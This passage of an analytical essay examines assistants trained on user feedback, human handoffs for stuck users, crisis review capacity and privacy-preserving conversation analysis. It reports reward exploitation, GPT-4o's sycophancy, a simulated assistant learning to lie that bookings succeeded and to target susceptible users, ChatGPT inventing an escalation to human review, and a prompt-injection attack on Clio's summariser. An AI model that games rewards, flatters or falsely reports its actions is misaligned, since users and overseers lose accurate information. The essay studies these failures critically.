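Jackson and colleagues argue that exploiting the reward is harder in live training than on a benchmark because real users "are less forgiving." They write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and each exploit reveals a flaw to fix.

It is hard to know whether the reward captures what users want. Cursor found the needless questions through its monitoring. Researchers at Meta found the unnecessary goodbyes by reading replies, while users were giving that version more hearts than before.

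Cursor's argument is weakest when harm takes time to appear. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but the shop owner's repair works for a week before failing. In that time, Cursor could release as many as 33 new versions. The version that wrote the formula would already have received its reward, and her complaint might count against a later version that didn't write it.

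In programming, some harms take months to build up. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller et al., 2025) compared 806 software projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The projects adopted Cursor before the company began live training of Composer, so that training didn't cause these effects. But a reward based on the first hour would have captured the extra speed and missed most of the later harm.

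Tracking edits for longer would help, but the results can depend on how they are analysed. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed code from the AI agent Devin sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only 3 did, no more than chance would produce. Code can also survive because nobody has noticed its faults.

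Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work. That would help if a program fails on the day the agent delivers it, but not if a formula fails the following week.

### The GPT-4o update

Users may also fail to expose a problem because they like the model's behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

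OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. This early assessment doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase.

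Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The live tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the new reward did, so they could easily have the same weakness.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction could reveal that users grow tired of flattery, but it wouldn't help someone who stays satisfied with wrong advice, such as the shop owner if she believes her books needn't match her bank records.

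### Learning which users to please

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown in simulations that this kind of training could go wrong. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one test, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or to continue as if nothing had happened.

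In simulated therapy conversations, some users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Averaging complaints over all users would hardly reveal this pattern. The trained model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

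The researchers tried to prevent this by adding safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying that bookings had succeeded, but learned to steer users away from booking.

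All the users were simulated. The susceptible ones initially had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent, but the model still learned to target them when their backgrounds gave other clues.

Later work shows that the result depends on what the model can tell about each user. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. They varied, from 0% to 50%, the share of users who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were to blame for a conflict. The Reddit community had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

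For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, the model became 3 to 4 points more likely to endorse people who were at fault. Without validation-seekers in training, it behaved like the original. To find out whether it had become worse at recognising fault, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of blameless people the model endorses, and F is the share of people at fault it endorses. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it endorses everyone more readily.

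As the share of validation-seekers rose from 0% to 50%, the model became more willing to endorse people whether or not they were at fault (c fell by 0.46). Its ability to distinguish the two groups, measured by d′, did not fall. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong helped people only slightly. Endorsement of those at fault rose by 11 points with this request and by 13 points without it.

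When each user's goal was stated during training, the model instead mostly targeted users who wanted validation. It endorsed at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault.

Persistent memory could supply this kind of information about users. Suppose an assistant has recorded that the shop owner accepts reassurance, while another customer keeps checking the numbers. A model rewarded for fewer complaints could learn to solve the problem for the customer who checks and only reassure the shop owner. This is an inference from the experiments, which used explicit goals or short backgrounds and did not test memories built up over many sessions.

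### Rewarding verified solutions

The most direct remedy is to reward results that the company can check outside the conversation. In the shop owner's case, the assistant would earn a reward only if her refund total matched the bank's records over the next few exports.

The reward must also include the problems that the model avoids:

reward = problems verified as solved / problems users brought.

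Suppose users bring 100 problems, and the model tries 50, solves 40 of them and avoids the other 50. Its success rate is 80% if the company counts only attempts, but 40% if it counts every problem. Counting every problem removes the incentive that led to Composer's broken commands.

Many problems have no reliable automatic check, and some are outside the assistant's control. For example, an assistant can't earn this reward by giving accurate advice to a visa applicant whose consulate is slow. Such cases need a separate standard, or training will favour problems that are easy to verify.

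### Waiting before judging

When no automatic check exists, a company can ask users to rate the help after they have seen the result. An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, so the assistant can raise it by making the user too optimistic. A later rating also reflects what actually happened.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with two versions of a shopping assistant. They trained one on a language model's immediate ratings and the other on ratings the model gave after a simulated outcome. Then 200 people each used one version to choose products, rated it, and rated it again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

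| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating afterwards, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants.

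Simulated outcomes make this method fast, but they can leave out the cause of a stuck problem. If the simulation omits the fact that the bank lists refunds twice, it may predict that the shop owner's formula will keep working. Real outcomes avoid this error but take weeks to collect. The company must also record which version gave the advice, and it will learn the outcome only from users who respond.

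Tracking whether users return is easier, but a return can mean different things. Zhu and colleagues trained Ash on a mix of 26 signals, including user insight, complaints and later visits. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version. Users also expressed more positive emotion and insight. Regular visits may be useful in mental health support, although the test did not measure symptoms. But if the shop owner comes back about the same formula, the repair failed.

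### Keeping a measure out of training

A company should also keep the rate of recurring problems out of the reward and use it as an independent check. If dissatisfied messages fall by 30% after training but the same share of problems keeps coming back, the company has reason to suspect that users are only complaining less.

Removing the complaint count from the reward isn't enough, because other scores can contain the same information. Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' emotional reactions with an overall rating from a model that knew neither the users' goals nor their emotion scores. Validation-seekers still increased endorsement by about three quarters as much, probably because the rater could see the users' reactions in the conversation. A rater that reads complaints in transcripts could similarly reward an assistant for preventing them.

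The check also loses some of its independence if the company repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of the model, though this puts less pressure on the measure than training does. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, choosing the best of 64 replies according to their mix of signals reduced complaints by 0.33 percentage points. Training a model on the same reward increased complaints by 0.84 points, even though the reward penalised them, and more than doubled the length of its replies. But choosing replies for agreement alone made users disclose less, so selection can cause harm too. The recurrence measure is safer as a reason to investigate or stop a release than as a score for ranking every candidate.

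The recurrence rate still misses users who give up, so the company should audit users who stop returning. In the example with 100 users, 70 don't complain under each new model. If the model really solves more problems, an audit would find that all 70 have a solution. In the other three cases, only 40 (57%) would have one.

Asking these users whether their problem is solved would still miss the ones the assistant has placated. If the shop owner believes small differences are normal, she may say everything is fine. With her permission, the auditor should compare her books with her bank account.

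## Passing a stuck user to a person

Even a well-trained assistant won't be able to solve some problems, because it lacks the necessary access or authority. It can then arrange a handoff, which transfers the user's problem to a person. This only helps if the person can do something the assistant can't. An employee of the shop owner's bank could change how the export lists refunds, while an employee of the company that makes the assistant could read her chats but couldn't change the bank's software.

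### From the flag to the outcome

Suppose the shop owner's issue record shows three failed repairs, and the system flags her as stuck. Staff can act on the flag if she has been using her bank's own support assistant, but often nobody can if she has been using a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

| Stage | Her bank's support assistant | A general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the flag | An employee who handles business accounts | Often nobody |
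| What they see | Her account, the export and the issue record | Her chats, at most |
| What they may do | Correct the export, or explain why each refund has two rows | Report a fault in the assistant |
| What she needs to hear | Who has the case and when they will reply | That only the bank can change the export |
| When the case closes | When the next exports match her account | When the bank has solved it, which the assistant learns only if she reports back |

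The bank employee needs a short summary rather than four transcripts. It could include three facts: the user wants her refund total to match her account, removing duplicates failed on three later exports, and nobody has looked at the original file. The employee then won't start by removing duplicates again, and the user won't have to tell the whole story a fifth time. A summary also keeps private anything else she told the assistant.

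A general assistant can write a message for her to send to the bank. The question "Why does the export list each refund twice, once as issued and once as settled?" is more likely to reach someone who knows the answer than "My refunds are wrong". When she next opens a chat about the refunds, the assistant can ask what the bank replied and add the reply to the record.

Either kind of case can close too early, for example if a company treats a customer's silence as a resolution, as Intercom can. If the shop owner's total is wrong again, her case should go back to the same employee, who already knows what has failed.

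### A handoff that never happened

An assistant can also claim to have passed on a problem when it hasn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes such a case in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), which analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him.

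When Brooks realised that none of this was true, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately, and it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". He asked whether that was true, and it claimed that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had added another manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT had invented all of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to request a human review and couldn't see whether an automatic system had raised a flag.

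Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. After an automated screening message, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered. He explained that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general explanation of why chatbots make things up, with advice to click thumbs-down on bad answers. He sent more evidence and got a third standard reply. The shop owner's repairs follow a similar pattern, with each new report getting a standard answer to a problem the user doesn't have.

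Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions and that many support staff aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis. But he found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the warning signs were detectable. Brooks had also reported the problem, but his report didn't seem to reach anyone who could act on it. This is a single case from 2025, so it can't show how often this happens or how OpenAI handles such reports now.

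A false promise of escalation can be worse than no handoff, because someone who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it. Another distressed user, who later died, believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Training can encourage such false claims. Williams and colleagues found that their simulated booking assistant learned to say failed bookings had succeeded. Adler recommends giving assistants an up-to-date list of their own features and testing whether they describe them honestly. A company could go further and let the assistant announce a handoff only after the support system has opened a case and returned its number.

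European law gives people a right to reach a human in some situations, but these rules are poorly suited to helping users who are stuck on a problem. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people ask for human intervention when a company makes a decision solely by automated means and that decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A faulty spreadsheet formula isn't such a decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, which carry or store other people's content, to offer a contact channel that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. That definition fits a social network better than an assistant that writes its own replies. Access to a person also isn't enough if that person can only send standard answers.

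### What OpenAI's reviewers can do

OpenAI has people who read flagged conversations, mainly to stop users from harming others. When its systems detect someone planning to do so, the conversation goes to a small team that can ban accounts, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. People who may harm themselves get help inside the chat, but they have to contact a person themselves. ChatGPT gives them a crisis line number, encourages them to talk to a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. When Axios published *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police and gave privacy as the reason.

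An employee who reads a flag and wants to act may need someone else's approval. Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated review had flagged the future attacker's conversations. Employees urged the company's leaders to warn the police, but the leaders decided not to.

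That decision was harder to make beforehand than it looks now, because many people who write disturbing things never attack anyone, and reporting them to the police can do serious harm. But a company can decide in advance who makes the decision and what evidence they need. Less serious cases also need someone with the authority to act. If the bank employee can see the duplicate rows but has no authority to get the export changed, the handoff only adds another delay.

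Reviewers can also be too few or too late. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with searching millions of ChatGPT messages. For a time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but not for distress, according to a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company therefore did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. Stuck problems could go unnoticed in the same way if reviewers aren't asked to look for them.

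### OpenAI's safety summaries

A warning sign may become clear only when someone compares several conversations. On Monday, a person might write about wanting to die, and on Wednesday they might ask in a new chat how strong a medicine is, which looks like an ordinary question without Monday's message.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a dangerous situation involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separate from ChatGPT's general memory, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. It may then try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest safer alternatives. Psychiatrists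 and psychologists helped decide when to create a summary and how long it should affect replies. OpenAI describes the summaries as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies and doesn't mention using them to alert a person.

The company tested the updates on conversations that imitated high-risk situations:

| Test | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm within one long conversation | Safe replies improved by 50% |
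| Harm to others within one long conversation | Safe replies improved by 16% |
| Suicide and self-harm across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Safe replies improved by 39% |
| Harm to others across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Safe replies improved by 52% |
| Relevance of the summaries to safety | 4.93 out of 5 |
| Factual accuracy of the summaries | 4.34 out of 5 |

The scores for relevance and accuracy come from more than 4,000 evaluations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind the percentages, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The tests used deliberately difficult cases and measured ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to people afterwards.

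Much of this design would also suit ordinary unresolved problems. Issue records could likewise be short and factual, though they would have to be kept longer. The assistant could use them only when the same problem comes up again, and the company could test whether they make unrelated conversations worse.

Factual accuracy, the weaker of the two scores, would matter more in an issue record. If a note wrongly lists the bank's file as checked, the next person may not look at it. Clinicians could advise on when suicidal thoughts call for extra caution, but no single profession could advise on when problems with spreadsheets, visa applications and printers need a person. The assistant would also have to find the right place to send each problem, whereas a crisis line can serve a whole country.

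Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026), in *TherapyProbe*, recommend adding up signs of risk across sessions and sending cases of sustained distress to a person. They tested three small mental health chatbots, which gave crisis resources in 85% to 92% of cases when asked directly about suicide. But all three missed the danger in some conversations where a simulated user revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several messages. The most common failure was to keep validating a user's hopelessness without offering another view or a way to cope. Each reply seemed kind on its own, but the user became more hopeless. These results support looking at more than one message at a time, but the study didn't test whether human review would help.

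### Estimating how many cases a system misses

To estimate how many cases its system misses, a company has to have people read conversations that the system did not flag. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Simulations* with 20,000 real conversations between users and the mental health chatbot Ash. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI.

Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot should respond to suicidal thoughts or self-harm with crisis resources such as the US hotline 988, and a separate classifier looks for the same signs. To find cases the classifier missed, a language model judged every conversation four times. In the first 10,000 conversations, from September 2025, a conversation was selected if it was flagged at least once, but in the second 10,000, from December, it had to be flagged at least three times.

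This produced 800 conversations, of which the classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians examined the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of those anyway. The remaining three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user received the hotline number two sessions later. In another, the user had received crisis resources a week earlier and got them again three days afterwards. Looking at single sessions can therefore make a system seem worse, as well as better, than it is across sessions.

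The failure rate of 0.38% (three in 800) applies only to conversations the language model had flagged. Clinicians would not have read any case the model missed, so the researchers also drew 600 conversations at random from all 20,000. Clinicians read these without knowing how the model had judged them and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model had flagged all six and wrongly flagged five others. Ash had provided crisis resources in all six.

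The other 19,400 conversations could still contain failures, even though none were found in the 600. As with the controls in a test for stuck problems, if a random sample of n cases contains no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 600 conversations, that is 0.5%, the upper limit Stamatis and colleagues report.

The 0.5% limit is equivalent to 100 of the 20,000 conversations. If 1% of all conversations involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm, as in the sample, only about 200 of the 20,000 would. Six cases are too few to estimate reliably how often Ash fails when someone is at risk. A system that failed in 39% of such conversations would still have a 5% chance of getting all six right. To show that the rate is below 5%, clinicians would need about 60 cases with no failures, which would mean reading around 6,000 conversations.

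The researchers also estimated the total by adjusting for cases the language model may have missed. The model detected all six cases in the random sample, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Dividing the three known failures by 100% and 54% gives between 3 and about 5.5 failures in 20,000 conversations. This assumes that Ash does equally well in the cases the model misses. It may do worse, since both can misinterpret indirect language. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk, and the classifier was not triggered when the user later wrote only in code.

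The same method could work for stuck problems, but a reviewer would need all of a user's sessions on the problem and, where possible, a record of what happened after the last one. The audit would also need a stricter standard of success. Stamatis and colleagues counted a case as handled when Ash provided crisis resources, whether or not the user called anyone. By that standard, an audit of stuck problems would count every referral to the bank as a solution.

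### The review load

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce more flags than people can read. Suppose a service has one million users and 1% of them are stuck. Each month, its detector finds 70% of the stuck users and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

correct flags = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.70 = 7,000,

false alarms = 1,000,000 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 19,800.

That makes 26,800 flags, of which 26% are correct. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 4,470 hours. If a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month, the company needs 28 reviewers.

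Most flags are wrong because users who aren't stuck outnumber those who are by 99 to 1. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Reducing false alarms therefore saves a lot of work. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other users instead of 2%, and still found 70% of the stuck ones, 59% of its flags would be correct and 12 or 13 reviewers would be enough. In practice, a stricter threshold would also miss more stuck users.

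The ten minutes cover only reading the case. If solving each real case takes another half hour, the company needs 22 more people, or 50 in total. If it hires only 20 people to do the reading, they can review 19,200 flags a month and leave 7,600 unread. After three months, 22,800 flags are waiting. A user flagged then will wait more than a month if the team reads the flags in order. The shop owner would receive at least four more faulty exports during that wait.

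Crises occur on an even larger scale. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) points out that, with 900 million users, this comes to 1.35 million people. Reading about each of them for ten minutes would take more than 5,600 people working 40 hours a week, even if the detector raised no false alarms.

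Reviewers will also disagree about some cases. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Asking a second person to check difficult cases could reduce mistakes but would add to reviewers' workload.

### Asking the user first

The assistant could ask flagged users whether they want help from a person before anyone reads their case. This would filter out many false alarms, since the novelist would have no reason to accept. Suppose 60% of the stuck users the detector finds accept the offer, along with 10% of those it flags by mistake:

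| Result per month | Review every flag | Ask the user first |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to review | 26,800 | 6,180 |
| Share of cases that are real | 26% | 68% |
| Stuck users whose case reaches a person | 7,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 28 | 6 or 7 |

Asking first cuts the work by more than three quarters but loses 2,800 stuck users. Some of them may think the problem is solved. If the assistant asks the shop owner at the end of a session, she'll probably say no because the total looks right. The assistant should ask when she opens the next session and reports that the total is wrong again. A permanent button for requesting a person would also help some of the 3,000 stuck users the detector misses, if someone is there to respond.

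Asking also protects privacy. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes the reported scale of this work. Because the readers are there to improve the model, a stranger may read about a user's problem without anyone helping to solve it. Constantin also notes a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company collecting the data must inform users. Before a handoff, the assistant could show the user the exact summary it plans to send, let them edit it, and name the team that will receive it.

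For ordinary stuck problems, that control is usually worth losing some cases. The shop owner can change her mind next week, but someone in immediate danger may not have that chance, and people who have told nobody else about their distress may be the least likely to accept an offer of human help. This is the best argument for automatic review in a crisis. But if people expect the assistant to alert their family or the police, some may stop telling it how they feel, and then it can't even give them a crisis line number.

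Automatic alerts can also fail to arrive. According to one report, ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal teenagers did not alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). The same week, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed tests in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A company should test the whole route, from a message sent on a test account to the alert on a parent's phone. A support desk can do the same by sending itself a made-up request from a stuck user and checking whether someone who can solve the problem replies.

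## Finding recurring failures across many users

A handoff helps one person at a time. If the shop owner's bank sends the same kind of export to all its business customers, hundreds of other people may be stuck on their refund totals too. Developers who knew this could make the assistant ask for the bank's file at the first complaint. To find out, they need a second kind of report, which shows how many people share a problem without revealing who they are.

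### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built its analysis tool Clio to find patterns in Claude conversations without having employees read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works.

First, a language model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wants, while leaving out private details. For one of the shop owner's sessions, the answer might be "fix a spreadsheet formula that adds up refunds".

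Next, software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A method called k-means sorts them into k groups. It assigns each list to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. This reduces

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖²,

where xᵢ is the list of numbers for conversation i and μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of its group. The analyst chooses k, which can be in the thousands.

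A stronger model then reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information. Willison, an independent software developer, quotes Anthropic staff as saying they aim for at least 1,000 users in every group.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 at 2024 prices. In a test of how well it identifies topics, Clio matched 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right topic out of 20, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the company has not validated questions about users' emotions or the model's behaviour, which a report on frustration would need.

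The protections also differ when Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse. In that case, the company keeps the small groups and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few employees have access.

### The Anthropic Insights pilot

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. One was the study of friction by Shao and colleagues at a Stanford laboratory. An Oxford laboratory is studying how users feel, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time Claude Code saves. According to Anthropic, Oxford's early results show that users pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed, but this doesn't establish whether the pushback came before or after Claude's response.

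None of the groups saw the Claude conversations, but they could first try their questions on WildChat, whose text they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so some questions that worked there produced misleading categories in the real study. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

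A badly worded question could easily exaggerate how often an assistant fails. If the model reviewing the conversations has to name a problem in every one, it will report one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic therefore recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable". It also advises against using the size of an open-ended group to measure how common a behaviour is, because two runs on the same data produce different groups.

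Privacy is also in dispute. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio using invented medical chats. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wrote fake chats with the same details so that Clio would group them with the target's. The fake chats also contained instructions for the summarising model to reveal the target's illness. The attacker submitted one chat fewer than the minimum group size, so Clio kept the group only if it included the target's chat. The attack recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases, and its confident answers were nearly always right.

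Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because it draws conversations at random and publishes the sampling dates only after a study. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London audited the pilot's results for two weeks and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. A monthly report on stuck problems would be more exposed to this attack than a single study, because everyone would know when the next sample was due.

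### Counting returning users

Clio counts conversations, so it can't distinguish four people who each ask about refunds once from one person who asks four times. It would probably put the shop owner's sessions in a large group about spreadsheet formulas, with nothing to link them to each other.

Random sampling makes this worse, because a study that includes 1% of all conversations has about a 0.06% chance of including at least two of her four. To study repeated failure, a company would have to sample accounts instead and include all of each user's sessions over several weeks.

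Software inside the company could then link each user's sessions by problem and produce one entry per user and problem, much like an issue record. A model would describe the problem without private details, and Clio's method would group the descriptions. The report would count users, with a separate count of those who came back after a failed attempt:

recurrence rate = users who returned after a failed attempt / users who brought the problem.

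With invented figures, part of such a report could look like this:

| Problem | Conversations | Users | Returned after a failed attempt | Recurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund total goes wrong with each new bank file | 2,900 | 1,200 | 480 | 40% |
| Add a column to a spreadsheet | 6,000 | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| Revise a chapter of a novel | 9,000 | 600 | Fewer than 50 | Not shown |

Ranking by the number of users who returned after a failure puts the refund problem first, whereas ranking by the number of conversations would put the novelists first, although few of them are stuck. The descriptions have to include what happened after the last attempt, or people with a faulty bank file would end up in the same group as people who mistyped a formula.

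The minimum size should apply to the count of returning users as well as to the whole group. Even then, readers can sometimes work out a hidden number. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so readers can tell that exactly one shows high frustration.

Adding random noise to the counts would give stronger protection. In differential privacy, a formal method for limiting what a result reveals about any one person, a company could publish

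published count = true count + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε and a smaller ε gives more privacy. If each user counts towards only one problem and ε = 0.5, the noise is typically about 3 users, which hardly matters when the true count is 480. It doesn't protect the written descriptions, however. Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy in Clio because it is hard to apply to such detailed text. A company could avoid this difficulty by publishing noisy counts for a fixed list of problems, but it would then miss problems that nobody had put on the list.

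Following users over time also creates new privacy risks, because several weeks of someone's problems are more distinctive than one conversation. Anthropic states that it would have to revisit its privacy analysis if it supported such studies. Requiring a large minimum group size can also hide failures that affect fewer people. If only 200 customers of a small bank have the refund problem, it would not appear under a minimum of 1,000 users.

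### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

Developers can miss a widespread failure even when many users complain about it for weeks. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covers complaints from Claude Code users in March and April 2026 that the tool ignored instructions, took poor shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had begun reading less code before editing it, and that people had to step in more often. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News. He pointed out that the stored files no longer showed all of Claude's reasoning, which could have affected her results, and listed two recent changes to how long Claude reasons by default.

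On 23 April, the company traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, which it describes in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
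| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

The bug came from an attempt to save time and computing costs. If a user left a conversation idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.

Anthropic's tests had given little warning. In them, less reasoning made Claude only slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It affected only conversations that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Several weeks of testing had found no harm from the instruction to write less, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in one evaluation.

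Some users were much more exposed to the bug than others because it appeared only in resumed conversations. A tester who always started a new conversation would never have seen it. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time in conversations he has left and resumed than in new ones, and he had 11 of them open at the time.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. After the bug appeared, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm its cause. The full explanation came seven weeks after the first change. Diagnosis took only part of that time, because Anthropic already knew it had reduced Claude's reasoning and left that change in place for a month while users complained.

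The explanation may also be incomplete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) finds that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes. But the shift in her data began in late February, before any of them. Cherny had also listed a change from 9 February that lets the model decide how long to reason, which isn't among the three.

### Criticism of Anthropic's response

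Many users were angrier about the response than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, was glad that Anthropic was addressing the problems but called the month-long wait "crummy".

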